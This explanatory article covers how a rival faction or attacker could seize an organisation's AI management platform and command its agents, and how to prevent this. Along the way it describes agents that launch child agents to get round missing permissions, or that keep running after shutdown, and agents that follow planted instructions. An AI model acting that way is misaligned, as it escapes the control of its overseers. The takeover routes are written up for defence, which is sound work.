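# Hijacking of AI management systems: how a rival group could take command of an organisation's AI agents, and how to prevent it

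## What an AI management platform controls and what taking it over means

An AI management platform, which engineers call the control plane, is the central system from which an organisation registers its AI agents and sets their permissions, instructions, credentials and updates. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools. A national tax authority might run three thousand agents, with different ones answering letters, matching returns against bank records and releasing refunds. If an administrator signs in to one console and raises the sum that refund agents may pay without a clerk's approval, all the refund agents work to the new limit within minutes. The agents do not check whether the head of the authority wanted the change, so they would also apply a change made by anyone else with the same login.

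Hijacking an AI management platform means gaining control of it and using it to command the organisation's AI agents. The hijackers may be any rival faction, meaning a group inside or outside the organisation that wants to command its systems in place of the lawful leadership.

### Agents and the credentials they act with

An agent acts either with a user's permissions or with its own. Microsoft (2026) gave an example of each when it announced the general release of its platform, Agent 365. An agent that organises an employee's inbox uses that employee's access, while an agent that sorts support tickets unattended has its own. Someone who takes over the first kind can do what that employee could do. The second kind keeps working when no user is present, and its permissions may differ from those of any one person.

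For larger jobs, an orchestrator, itself an agent, splits the task and assigns the parts to other agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the agents in such systems as using tools on delegated authority, sharing persistent memory and sending each other messages. It points out that an approval screen may show a person only the first agent's stated aim, while a second agent calls a payment service and a third changes a financial database. A person who gives an orchestrator an order can therefore set agents to work without knowing they exist.

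Each of these steps needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. The identity system creates logins, resets them and sets what each is allowed to do. Microsoft's identity system is called Entra, and each agent in Agent 365 has its own Entra identity. According to Microsoft's documentation, a shared template called the "agent identity blueprint" holds the credentials, and the agent identities themselves have none. The blueprint obtains access tokens, which work as temporary passes, on the agents' behalf.

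According to Microsoft's description of blueprints, an administrator can also set an access policy on a blueprint that applies to every agent made from it. If the administrator grants the blueprint permissions for certain resources, all its agents receive them automatically, and disabling the blueprint stops them all from logging in. A leading product therefore works much like the tax authority's console, where one change takes effect in thousands of places.

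The same design concentrates the risk. According to Compass Security (2026), a security-testing firm, the blueprint holds the credentials while the individual identities hold the permissions, so compromising those credentials may affect every agent under the blueprint. Datadog's security researchers describe the arrangement in the same way. A thief with those credentials can use the permissions the agents already have, but still needs an administrator's consent to add new ones. An administrator account, a login that can change the platform's settings or the agents under it, is more valuable to an attacker.

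### The platform's powers

An AI management platform governs agents but does not do their work. Microsoft's Agent 365 is one such platform, while a separate product, Windows 365 for Agents (still in preview in May 2026), supplies managed cloud computers on which agents use applications and complete tasks. An intruder on one of those computers has taken over a place where agents work, but an intruder in the management console can change the rules under which many agents operate.

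Microsoft's Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month. The most similar product from another company is ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, which ServiceNow calls Super Intelligence Control Tower in its September 2026 documentation. The companies' own descriptions allow a comparison of the two products, power by power. The sources for Agent 365 are *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) and Microsoft's guide for administrators. The sources for ServiceNow's product are *Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower* and the *AI Control Tower release notes*.

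| Power | Agent 365 | ServiceNow's control tower | In hostile hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | One registry lists each agent's owner, permissions, data and tools | Discovers agents, models and prompts on its own platform and in Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds | A map of the agents worth taking |
| Permit | Administrators allow or block tools across the organisation | Stewards maintain agent identities and access controls | Wider permissions for chosen agents |
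| Instruct | Administrators can give an agent a new owner, who may edit it | System owners and stewards adjust configuration, prompts and tools | New aims under a familiar name |
| Update | Administrators publish agents and install them for some users or for all | Administrators configure which companies' models the agents use and where data goes | An altered agent, or a different model, across the organisation |
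| Watch | Shows activity, connections between agents and risk warnings | Scores agents' interactions for quality and safety | A view of what the defenders can see |
| Stop | Administrators block or delete agents | Administrators deactivate and reinstate agents | Inconvenient agents off, useful ones on |

Most of these powers involve changing settings rather than giving agents orders. An attacker who wants to misdirect refunds, for example, may only need to widen an agent's permissions or swap one of its tools.

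The powers also vary more between agents than a table suggests. When an administrator blocks an agent made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, it is affected in Outlook, Teams and other applications, but blocking one made with Microsoft Foundry, a tool for developers, affects only its availability in Copilot Chat. Administrators can reassign shared agents from only two of Microsoft's building tools. ServiceNow's emergency stop, a command that halts agents or removes their permissions at once, has only "limited support" for agents on Google's cloud. Neither an attacker nor a defender will be able to use every power on every agent in the registry, so anyone assessing a platform should record which of the six powers work on each group of agents.

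ServiceNow distinguishes five kinds of user, including stewards, who oversee the inventory, and risk and compliance staff. This separation gives less protection than it seems to, because the administrator also maintains users and roles, and so can presumably assign the other roles.

Platforms have begun to govern agents on other platforms. Fortune (2026) reported that ServiceNow was extending its control tower to agents in Microsoft's Agent 365 ecosystem, wherever they were built. Microsoft has previewed a link that brings agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds into its own registry. ServiceNow can also revoke agents' session tokens through the identity provider Okta. Each link saves administrators work, but may also let an attacker who captures an account in one product act on agents in another.

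Governments are building at the same scale. The Pentagon's central AI service, GenAI.mil, had more than two million users in a single week, according to a senior official cited in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Staff made over 40,000 custom agents in the first week after a tool for building them arrived, and have deployed more than half a million since, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One article sponsored by Google, the tool's maker. These figures measure adoption, not what the agents are allowed to do. A hijacker would gain less from half a million agents that draft memos than from fifty that can move money or change personnel records. But CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, warned jointly with Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies and the US National Security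 Agency that organisations increasingly put agents into mission-critical systems. The risks they listed include agents gaining more privileges than they should have and gaps in accountability.

### Who is entitled to command, and who is obeyed

Formal authority is the right to command, given by a statute, a board resolution or a contract. Effective authority is the ability to get commands carried out. In an office staffed by people, the same person usually has both, because a clerk knows the director by sight and will phone somebody if a stranger sends an unusual order.

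The software checks only whether the credential is genuine and still valid, and whether the account behind it has permission for the command. It can do this in a fraction of a second against a stored record. Who lawfully leads a ministry depends on facts outside the machine, and sometimes on a court that has yet to rule. Designers therefore settle that question once, when the organisation issues the login, and the software treats the login as proof of authority from then on. If sensitive commands also need confirmation from a second authorised person, one captured account is not enough to run them, but the software still checks only the two credentials, not whether the people using them have lawful authority.

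This is why formal and effective authority can end up with different people without any fault in the software. When a board votes to dismiss its chief of technology, her formal authority ends immediately, but her effective authority lasts until somebody changes the identity system, and a little of it can remain after that. Okta warns administrators that a fully disabled agent can obtain no new tokens, but the tokens it already has remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them separately.

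Microsoft's records show the same split. An agent may have a "sponsor", the person or group accountable for it, whom security staff would contact after an incident. The sponsor field records who is responsible, while the blueprint obtains the tokens the agent uses to act. Audit logs record a blueprint's actions under the blueprint's own identity, so investigators can see which account acted but still have to find out who was using it.

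*When AI Agents Become the Supply Chain* (Abutbul, 2026) proposes asking of any agent incident what supplied the intent, what authority turned it into an action, and what changed as a result. Abutbul writes for a company that sells protection for AI systems, but the questions are useful regardless of which product an organisation buys. In one of his demonstrations, the attacker has no login, but a planted file gives a coding agent a new aim, which the agent pursues with authority it already has. Because the intent and the authority come from different places, a defender can put a check between them. A captured management platform supplies both, so the order comes through the proper channel from an account entitled to give it, and a check on the credential will find nothing wrong.

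### Theft, sabotage and takeover

A break-in can succeed without giving the intruder command of an organisation's AI agents. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a criminal who used their own team of AI agents to compromise thousands of other parties' credentials. This was theft rather than a takeover, because what the criminal gained was logins. Stolen logins can lead to a takeover only if one of them opens an administrator account, or something close to it, and somebody uses that account to command the agents.

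Sabotage destroys or halts an organisation's systems. Deleting a single blueprint also deletes the identities of all the agents made from it, although Microsoft keeps them recoverable for 30 days. An administrator who deletes an agent made with Microsoft's Agent Builder also deletes its files, and that deletion is permanent. The attack on the medical-technology company Stryker was sabotage carried out through an ordinary device-management system. Sabotage can do enormous harm, but it is usually obvious, and the lawful leadership is still there to rebuild.

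In a takeover, the agents keep running but somebody else directs them. The new commander has to keep control for as long as the purpose requires, which is harder than breaking in once. One way is to stay hidden and share control with administrators who suspect nothing. The tax authority's agents would go on answering letters and matching returns, and only a certain class of refunds would go somewhere new. The other way is to shut the lawful administrators out, which can be done with ordinary functions. When an administrator reassigns an agent in Microsoft's system, the new owner receives full rights to edit and delete it, along with the files the previous owner uploaded. The previous owner loses all access, including the right to read. Companies need this function whenever an employee leaves, but a faction could use it to lock a rival's staff out of their own agents.

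An attack can also change from one kind to another. A faction that expects to lose a platform it has taken over may wreck it first, and criminals can threaten to wreck a platform unless they are paid.

### Who might try

A foreign state normally starts outside, without valid credentials, and can be patient. It may want secrets, or the ability to paralyse an agency in a crisis. Open command is less attractive to it because officials who discover that a foreign power is running their agents have a strong reason to disconnect them. Criminals mostly want money. They need control only while payments are coming in or a victim is willing to pay, so a short takeover may be enough.

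An insider, such as an administrator who sides with a group of officers or executives, already has a working login, so defences against stolen passwords don't help. Limits on what any one account may do alone can stop an insider.

A takeover is hardest to describe as an attack when rival claimants each say they lead the same organisation. For example, a board may dismiss a chief executive who maintains that the vote was invalid, or two people may claim a ministry after a disputed election. Each side may have loyal administrators with genuine credentials, and each may sincerely call the other the hijacker. The platform cannot determine which side is legitimate. It carries out any valid command it receives, including one to remove the other side's accounts, so the side that acts faster may hold effective authority for weeks before a court rules on who had formal authority.

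As of early December 2026, no faction of any of these kinds is publicly known to have seized a government through an AI management platform. This is only mildly reassuring, because products such as Agent 365 are new, few agencies have yet given agents decisions important enough to motivate a coup, and a hidden takeover would not be public. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, from attacks on ordinary management systems, smaller incidents with AI software, and experiments.

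Attacks on ordinary systems are good evidence of how attackers take over administrator accounts, because AI platforms often rely on the same logins and identity system. They are weaker evidence of what happens after a takeover, because an AI model may refuse an order or carry it out badly, whereas a laptop wipes itself when it receives the command. Experiments can show that an agent follows a planted instruction, but researchers usually run them in small settings they built themselves.

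Defenders also can't rely on an existing checklist. Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories, and found that none covered the majority of threats in any category. The list of threats came largely from a generative AI model, with expert review, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution. But a platform that satisfies one of these frameworks may still have gaps that the framework doesn't cover.

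## Find out who can command the agents

Every AI management platform has a list of administrators, but the list can leave out others who can command the agents: people who can take over an administrator's login, and people who can alter the software that the agents run. A defender can find them by drawing the organisation's permissions as a graph. Each point is an account, system or agent, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first can command or change the second.

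An account's reach is all the agents it can command, directly or through any chain of permissions. To find it, a defender starts at the account, follows every arrow leading from it, and repeats this from each new point until no new ones turn up. The smallest controlling group for a set of agents is the fewest accounts that can together command all of them.

The graph covers only authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against confusing an authority graph with a map of where information flows. Someone who sends an agent a document may influence what it does but has no permission to command it, so the graph has no arrow from the sender to the agent. Delegation among agents can branch and merge, so an account may reach the same agent by several routes.

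### A ministry with 1,000 agents

Suppose a ministry manages 1,000 agents from one platform, which lists eight administrators with full powers. Two other people run the identity system and can reset any login, including the eight administrators' logins. Four engineers can change the software updates that go out to every agent.

Each of the eight platform administrators has an arrow directly to the agents. Each identity administrator has arrows to those eight administrators' accounts, and can reach the agents through any one of them. Each engineer has an arrow to the update system, which has an arrow to the agents. In total, 14 people can each command all 1,000 agents, so the smallest controlling group is one person.

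The ministry then requires a second approval on the platform, so that a sensitive command from one administrator runs only after another confirms it. On the graph, the eight separate arrows are replaced by joint arrows, each of which starts from two accounts and which only someone who controls both can use. None of the eight administrators can now give a sensitive command alone, but an identity administrator can reset two of their logins, give a command from one account and confirm it from the other. An engineer can also still send out an altered update without touching the platform's settings.

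| Where the ministry requires a second approval | Who can still command all 1,000 agents alone | Smallest controlling group |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | All 14 people | 1 |
| Platform | 2 identity administrators and 4 engineers | 1 |
| Platform and identity system | 4 engineers | 1 |
| Platform and updates | 2 identity administrators | 1 |
| Platform, identity system and updates | Nobody | 2 |

Platform commands, login resets and updates can each be used to control the agents, so the size of the smallest controlling group depends on whichever route needs the fewest people. Even if the ministry required five people for every platform command, one identity administrator could still take control by resetting all five logins.

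With all three rules in force, 35 pairs of people can still command the agents: 28 pairs of platform administrators, one pair of identity administrators and six pairs of engineers. A mixed pair, such as an engineer and a platform administrator, cannot, because neither can confirm the other's commands. This count assumes that each person has one account. If one of the eight platform administrators also has a spare administrator account for testing, she can confirm her own commands. The rules also have to cover every action that has the same effect as a restricted one. For example, an identity administrator who needs approval to reset a login, but not to create an administrator account, can still act alone.

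The answer also depends on which agents matter. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents pay grants, and the head of the grants office can edit their instructions. She is not among the 14, because she cannot command the other 950 agents, but she is a controlling group of one for the 50 that pay grants. A defender should repeat the calculation for each set of agents that could do serious harm. A computer can test every account alone and then every pair, because even 5,000 accounts make only about 12.5 million pairs.

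### Where the method comes from

Network defenders have used graphs like this since the 1990s. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) described what became known as attack graphs. Each point is a stage of an attack, and each arrow is an action the attacker could take, labelled with its effort or likelihood. A standard shortest-path calculation can then find the easiest way in. Drawing these graphs by hand was slow and led to mistakes. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002) produced them with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can get into. It also analysed which attacks a defender should block first.

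Early attack graphs mostly covered software flaws. Later work showed that an intruder could spread widely through a network using ordinary permissions. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied "identity snowball" attacks, in which an intruder on one computer uses the logins of people signed in there to get into others. They tested their system, Heat-ray, on an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. Its recommended changes to permissions cut by 96% the number of machines from which someone could start a large attack of this kind.

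In 2016 Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder released BloodHound, a free tool that draws such attack paths for Active Directory, Microsoft's identity system for office networks. Attackers and defenders both use it, and later versions also cover Microsoft's cloud identity system. Since AI management platforms often rely on the same systems, a ministry may already have the tools to draw the upper part of its graph, from people to administrator accounts. The ministry itself will have to add most of the arrows to and between agents.

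Those arrows can change quickly. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes storing delegations, their limits and the resources they cover as one graph, and checking each request against the current graph. Some arrows carry conditions. In one example, an employee lets an email agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network. A map drawn once a quarter would miss a delegation that lasted an afternoon, so a defender should generate the map from current records and keep the old versions for investigations.

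Removing one arrow may also leave a hijacker with access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA, in which a user keeps access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent route to it remains valid. An employee who works on two projects can therefore leave one and keep access. But to remove a hijacker, the ministry would have to find and cut every one of their routes.

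### Routes that inventories miss

Suppliers' support staff can often sign in to a customer's systems to fix faults. They are not on the customer's staff list, and dozens of them may share one account. Microsoft reported in October 2021 that Nobelium, a Russian state hacking group, had targeted more than 140 companies that resell or manage cloud services, and had broken into as many as 14. Microsoft believed the group wanted to use the companies' access to their customers' systems. Many customers had given resellers broad, standing administrator rights, and Microsoft responded by testing narrower ones.

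Recovery accounts are emergency logins for when the normal way of signing in fails, so they are often exempt from the usual rules. If the ministry's recovery account can switch off the second approval, anyone who can open the safe containing its password can command all 1,000 agents.

Several people or programs may use the same service account, a login meant for software. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 21% of organisations governed their agents' access with shared credentials or service accounts that had broad permissions. Nguyen and colleagues describe twenty agents that use one database password. If one of them looks up salaries, the database log shows only the shared login, so an investigator cannot tell which agent did it. On the graph, each of the twenty agents and each person who knows the password has an arrow to that login.

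Old tokens are easy to overlook because they can keep working after an administrator has disabled the agent that holds them. Organisations took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials and similar secrets, according to *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026). *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), an industry body's survey for the company Token Security, found that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Many agents that nobody had needed for a long time still had their permissions.

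Some agents never enter the registry. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that staff build agents inside customer databases and project trackers, where they often run on an employee's credentials and escape identity controls. An agent that uses an employee's credentials has the same arrows as that employee.

An agent's permissions can also give whoever commands it access to the systems that govern agents. In a survey by Netskope (2026), a security company, code repositories accounted for 25% of agents' write access and identity systems for 8%. In the Palo Alto Networks survey that Riley reported, 73% of respondents let agents modify code, software pipeline settings or live systems. If the ministry gave its help desk an agent that could reset any password, a help-desk supervisor who commanded that agent could use it to take over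 an administrator's login. She would then have a reach of 1,000 agents, although a list of who commands which agents would show only one under her name.

### Routes between agents

Agents that can create other agents add points to the graph while it is in use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent that gets round a missing permission by launching another agent to act for it, and child agents that keep running, out of sight, after somebody has shut down the agent that launched them. *When Child Inherits* (2026) looks for the cause in the difference between the permissions that designers intend a new agent to have and those that the software gives it. The ministry should therefore draw an arrow from each agent that can create others to the most powerful agent it could create, even if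 it has not yet done so.

An orchestrator needs particular attention because it passes on authority as part of its normal work. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that whoever takes over an orchestrator may gain authority over many agents below it without a separate grant. The catalogue of threats by Nguyen and colleagues describes several ways this can happen. A supervising agent may hold every permission its workers could need, and the workers may inherit all of them. A compromised orchestrator may give a malicious agent a trusted role if nothing verifies who assigns the roles. An agent with few permissions may pass requests to one with more, so it can do much more than its own permissions suggest.

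The same catalogue includes two routes that bypass the orchestrator. Some organisations use one central certificate authority, a service that issues the digital certificates agents use to recognise each other. Anyone who controls it can create impostors that the other agents accept. Other organisations let an agent decide whether a software change is good enough to release, so anyone who controls that agent may be able to get a malicious change approved. If the ministry used such an agent as the second approver for updates, an engineer who could also change the agent's settings could again act alone.

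The catalogue lists conceivable threats, not actual incidents, so it doesn't show which routes attackers are likely to use. It is most useful as a set of questions to ask about each group of agents.

### How many organisations could draw the map

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many organisations would struggle to find out who can command their agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* covers one of the earliest, which SailPoint commissioned in May 2025. Two later surveys compared confidence with practice. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers a survey of Microsoft 365 users, and *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers one of IT and security managers more widely.

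| Survey | Sample | Commercial interest | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (Help Net Security) | 353 IT professionals on five continents | SailPoint, which sells identity security, sponsored it | 52% could track and audit all the data their agents used or shared |
| June 2026 (Okta) | 306 security executives in six countries | Okta, which sells identity systems, sponsored it | 47% were confident they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what agents accessed |
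| September 2026 (Poireault) | 327 decision-makers in the US and UK | Syskit, which sells governance tools, sponsored it | 91% were confident they could see what agents could reach; 22% had a formal policy on agents' access |
| October 2026 (Zorz) | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An executive of Illumio, a security company, commented on the results | 84% claimed to see how AI accessed data and systems; 49% could audit every action an agent took |
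| November 2026 (Riley) | 2,800 security staff and executives in ten countries | Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, sponsored it | Two in five could not reconstruct what an agent had done |

Respondents were much more confident when asked a general question than when asked what they could produce. In the Syskit survey, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could have given an auditor a full report within an hour, and 55% would have needed a day or longer. In the survey for Token Security, 68% believed they could see their agents well, although 82% had unknown agents. The sponsors profit from alarming results, and respondents have a reason to make their own departments look good, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between general confidence and specific ability is more convincing because it appears in surveys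 with different sponsors and samples.

Scattered records make it harder to find out who can command the agents. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which drew on a survey for the identity company Strata. Organisations kept registries in custom databases (60%) and in the identity system (42%), and some used more than one place. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments. Ownership is often unclear too. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, just 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

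All these figures measure what agents can do or have done, not how many organisations know which accounts can command their agents. An organisation with a perfect registry of its agents could still overlook the two identity administrators and the four engineers. A security team can test itself by picking one agent that handles money and asking for a list of everyone who could change its behaviour by any route. If the list takes days to produce, or contains only the platform's administrators, the organisation does not yet have a usable map.

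### What the map cannot show

The graph shows only permissions that somebody granted and recorded. A software flaw can let an intruder do something that no permission allows, so an account may be able to do more than the graph shows. Such flaws can also be in the supplier's own systems, above the customer's platform. Defenders can add known flaws as extra arrows, as the early attack graphs did, but not flaws that nobody has found.

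Undocumented permissions have the same effect. An engineer may have copied a password into a script years ago, or a supplier may have kept a login after its contract ended. Comparing the map with activity logs will expose some of these, because a logged action with no matching route means the map is missing an arrow. It won't expose permissions that nobody has used.

Even a complete map can mislead about the risk of collusion. When the ministry has all three approval rules, its smallest controlling group is two people, but that number doesn't show whether any two people would work together. If a rival faction won over two of the 14 at random, there is a 38% chance they would be one of the 35 pairs that could take control. With three recruits, the chance of having such a pair would be 82%. With four it would be certain, because the 14 people belong to only three teams and at least two of the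 four would share one. A faction that chose its recruits carefully would need only two. It might not even have to persuade them separately, because the two identity administrators probably report to the same manager, who has no account on the platform but may be able to order both of them to act.

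## Protect the administrators' accounts and require a second approval

Once a defender knows which accounts can command the agents, the next step is to make those accounts hard to capture and to ensure that capturing one is not enough to take command. The clearest case of attackers turning a management platform against its owner is the March 2026 attack on the medical-technology company Stryker, which involved laptops and phones rather than AI agents.

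### The attack on Stryker

Stryker makes surgical tools, implants and hospital beds, and has more than 53,000 employees. It used Microsoft Intune, which lets IT staff remotely install software on employees' devices and change their settings. They can also erase a device, which companies need to do when somebody loses a phone. On 11 March attackers got into Intune and used the erase command against the company. According to a letter from its chief executive (Stryker, 2026), this made laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable.

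An unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers compromised one administrator account, created another with the Global Administrator role, and then wiped devices from 5 to 8 a.m. UTC (Paganini, 2026, *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*). Global Administrator is the most powerful role in Microsoft's identity system. The security company SOCRadar cautions that Stryker has not publicly confirmed this sequence of events.

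The number of devices wiped is also uncertain. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had wiped more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems. BleepingComputer's source put the number at nearly 80,000 devices. Stryker gave no number in its letter or its updates to customers. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* stated the larger figure as fact, but that figure matches the claim made by Handala, which had a reason to exaggerate.

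Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported on 23 March that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, although the file could not spread. This corrected the company's first report that they had used no malware. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator the same day, added that the disruption had extended beyond the company's Microsoft systems. A malware scanner might have caught the file, but it would not be expected to block the wipe, which needed no malware. Intune was carrying out a genuine command from an account with permission to give it.

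Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian activist group. On 19 March the US Justice Department announced it had seized four websites used by Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, including the one where Handala had claimed responsibility for the attack. The announcement links the ministry more directly to that claim than to the break-in.

The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Some patients who needed personalised implants had their operations rescheduled. Britain's National Health Service reported that the attack had affected some orders and that an interim ordering system was in place, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stryker's products kept working, but some hospitals in Maryland temporarily cut their connections to the company as a precaution. According to court papers cited by The Record, clinicians had to rely on radio consultation and verbal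 descriptions.

On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, Stryker told the regulator that it was fully operational, MassDevice reported. In its first-quarter results, Stryker said its manufacturing had recovered in the week of 1 April and reported sales growth of 2.4%, which it said the attack had reduced. According to MedTech Dive, the company still expected no material effect on its full-year growth forecast of 8% to 9.5%.

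Intune already offered the most relevant safeguard, a second approval for wipe commands. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* (2025) had listed it as a countermeasure a year before the attack. Public accounts do not show whether Stryker had turned it on. In *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About*, Perez (2026) reported that it was off in most of the organisations he assessed for the security company TrustedSec. He argues that with the safeguard on, a wipe request from a captured account would have waited in a queue, giving the organisation time to respond.

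Requiring a second approval may not be enough if the rule covers only wipes. According to the press account, the attackers ended up with two administrator accounts, the one they captured and the one they created. A Global Administrator can normally change who belongs to a group, which could include the group of approvers, so the attackers might have been able to approve their own wipe. To prevent this, an organisation also has to require a second approval for creating administrators and choosing approvers.

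### CISA's advice and its counterpart for agents

On 18 March, CISA (2026) issued an alert, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker, urging organisations to protect their device-management systems. The alert does not mention AI agents, but each of its recommendations has an equivalent for AI management platforms.

| CISA's advice on managing devices | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Give each role only the permissions it needs, over only the users and devices it needs | Someone who edits the agents that answer letters cannot edit those that pay refunds |
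| Require phishing-resistant logins for powerful accounts | Require them on the platform, the identity system and the update system |
| Require a second approval for wiping devices | Require one for deleting agents, or the blueprint they share |
| Require one for scripts and applications | Require one for changing agents' instructions, tools, models and software |
| Require one for changing roles | Require one for widening permissions, reassigning agents and appointing administrators or approvers |

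Narrow roles limit the damage from a captured account. If eight administrators each managed an eighth of a tax authority's agents, a thief who stole one login could command only an eighth of them. Each group would probably need two administrators so that one could take leave, which would raise the share to a quarter. Perez also recommends separating dangerous commands from routine ones. At the tax authority, most administrators could then correct the wording of a letter, but only a few could raise the refund limit.

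Narrow roles limited the damage from a break-in described by Microsoft (2026). A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2949 had taken over a user's account and tried to add its own credentials to an application's login, which would have let it keep its access after the user's password changed. The attempt failed because the group didn't have enough permissions, but it still copied files from its victims' cloud storage.

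Microsoft (2026), in the guidance behind CISA's alert, also recommends granting the strongest permissions only for a limited time. If an administrator activates her role for two hours a week, someone who steals her session during the other 166 hours gets no administrator permissions from it. The thief could still try to activate the role, so activation should also require approval. Tenable's *5.3.4 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Global Administrator role activation*, an item from a widely used security checklist, requires this approval and calls for at least two approvers.

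A phishing-resistant login uses a cryptographic key that works only with the real site, so an administrator who visits a convincing copy has no code to give away. Ordinary two-step logins are weaker because, as Perez warns, a fake site placed between the user and the real one can capture the session after the user completes both steps.

Attackers can still deceive the people who use or manage phishing-resistant logins. Since May 2026, Microsoft (2026) has observed break-ins that begin with deception about passkeys, which are one type of these logins. The organisation therefore has to protect the registration and replacement of keys as carefully as the login itself. Otherwise, an attacker who convinces the help desk that they are an administrator with a lost key may receive a new one.

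Perez often finds administrators managing devices from the same account and laptop that they use for email. He recommends separate accounts and dedicated computers, with at least one spare that the management system cannot wipe. Organisations that use AI agents should also ensure that no agent can operate the computers from which administrators manage the platform, because an agent with access to an administrator's open session could submit or approve commands in her name.

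Security keys also don't protect logins that belong to software. Perez describes applications that can control every device in Intune without anyone signing in, some of them left over from reporting tools or abandoned trials. An AI management platform may have similar connections, so its owner should remove any that nobody can explain and restrict where the others can connect from.

### How a second approval works

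Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the procedure in Intune. An administrator submits a change with a reason, and a member of the approver group accepts or rejects it. If the approver accepts, the requester must then complete the change. Nobody can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator, and a request expires if nobody acts on it for three days.

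Similar products differ in ways that affect security. In the version from Snowflake, a cloud data company, a command needs two approvals by default, but the requester's own vote counts if they are on the list of approvers. Administrators can lower the minimum to one, which would let such a requester act alone. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* recommends requiring at least two. Snowflake also makes the requester rerun exactly the command that the approvers saw, so nobody can get a harmless command approved and then run a different one.

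The rule also has to cover commands sent by software. In Intune, Microsoft applies the rule to commands sent through the programming interface as well as those from the administrators' console. Google has separate approval settings for the two. On an AI management platform, an agent may submit a request using an administrator's permissions, so the platform should treat the agent and that administrator as the same person. Otherwise the administrator could approve a change that their own agent requested.

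### What the second approval adds, in numbers

Suppose eight administrators each have a 2% chance per year of having their account hijacked. If these events are independent, the chance that all eight accounts stay safe is 0.98⁸, or 85.1%, so the chance that at least one is hijacked is 14.9%. The chance that exactly one is hijacked is 8 × 0.02 × 0.98⁷, or 13.9%, which leaves 1.0% for two or more. Requiring a second administrator's approval would therefore reduce the yearly chance of losing control of the platform from about one in seven to about one in a hundred.

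Better logins and fewer administrators make the second approval more effective. If better logins halved each account's risk to 1%, the chance of losing at least one account would roughly halve, to 7.7%, and the chance of losing at least two would fall by about three quarters, to 0.3%. Reducing the number of administrators from eight to four, with the risk still at 2% each, would lower the chances to 7.8% for at least one account and 0.2% for at least two.

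The 2% is an illustrative assumption, and an organisation should try several values. The 1.0% result is slightly too high because it includes cases in which different attackers take over two accounts months apart and could not use them together. However, the calculation assumes that each account is compromised independently of the others, and if that is wrong, the result can be far too low.

If account captures were independent, capturing one account would not make the next any easier to capture. In years when at least one account was captured, another would be captured only about 7% of the time. But after Storm-2949 took its first account, it used the same deception and the same abuse of self-service password resets to take three more. Microsoft does not describe these as administrator accounts, and one incident is not enough to establish a rate, but a weakness in a reset procedure exposes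 every administrator who uses it.

A single help desk can have the same effect if an attacker persuades its staff to reset several logins. A shared device can too, such as a computer that all eight administrators use to manage the platform. The table shows how much the result depends on such links.

| Assumption about the eight accounts | At least one falls in a year | At least two fall in a year |
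|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | 14.9% | 1.0% |
| As above, plus a 1% chance of a shared failure that exposes all eight | 15.8% | 2.0% |
| As above, but with a 5% chance of a shared failure | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| No shared failure, but an attacker with one account has an even chance of getting another | 14.9% | 7.5% |

Even a small shared risk can therefore outweigh all the independent ones. Different staff should handle different administrators' resets, and administrators who approve each other's commands should not share a computer.

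None of these figures covers insiders. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an engineer at an industrial-gas company who locked its administrators out of their network in 2023. The attack came with a demand for $750,000, and the engineer was later sentenced to 32 months in prison. Requiring a second approval for changes to administrators' logins is designed to stop someone acting alone, but it cannot stop two administrators from the same faction working together.

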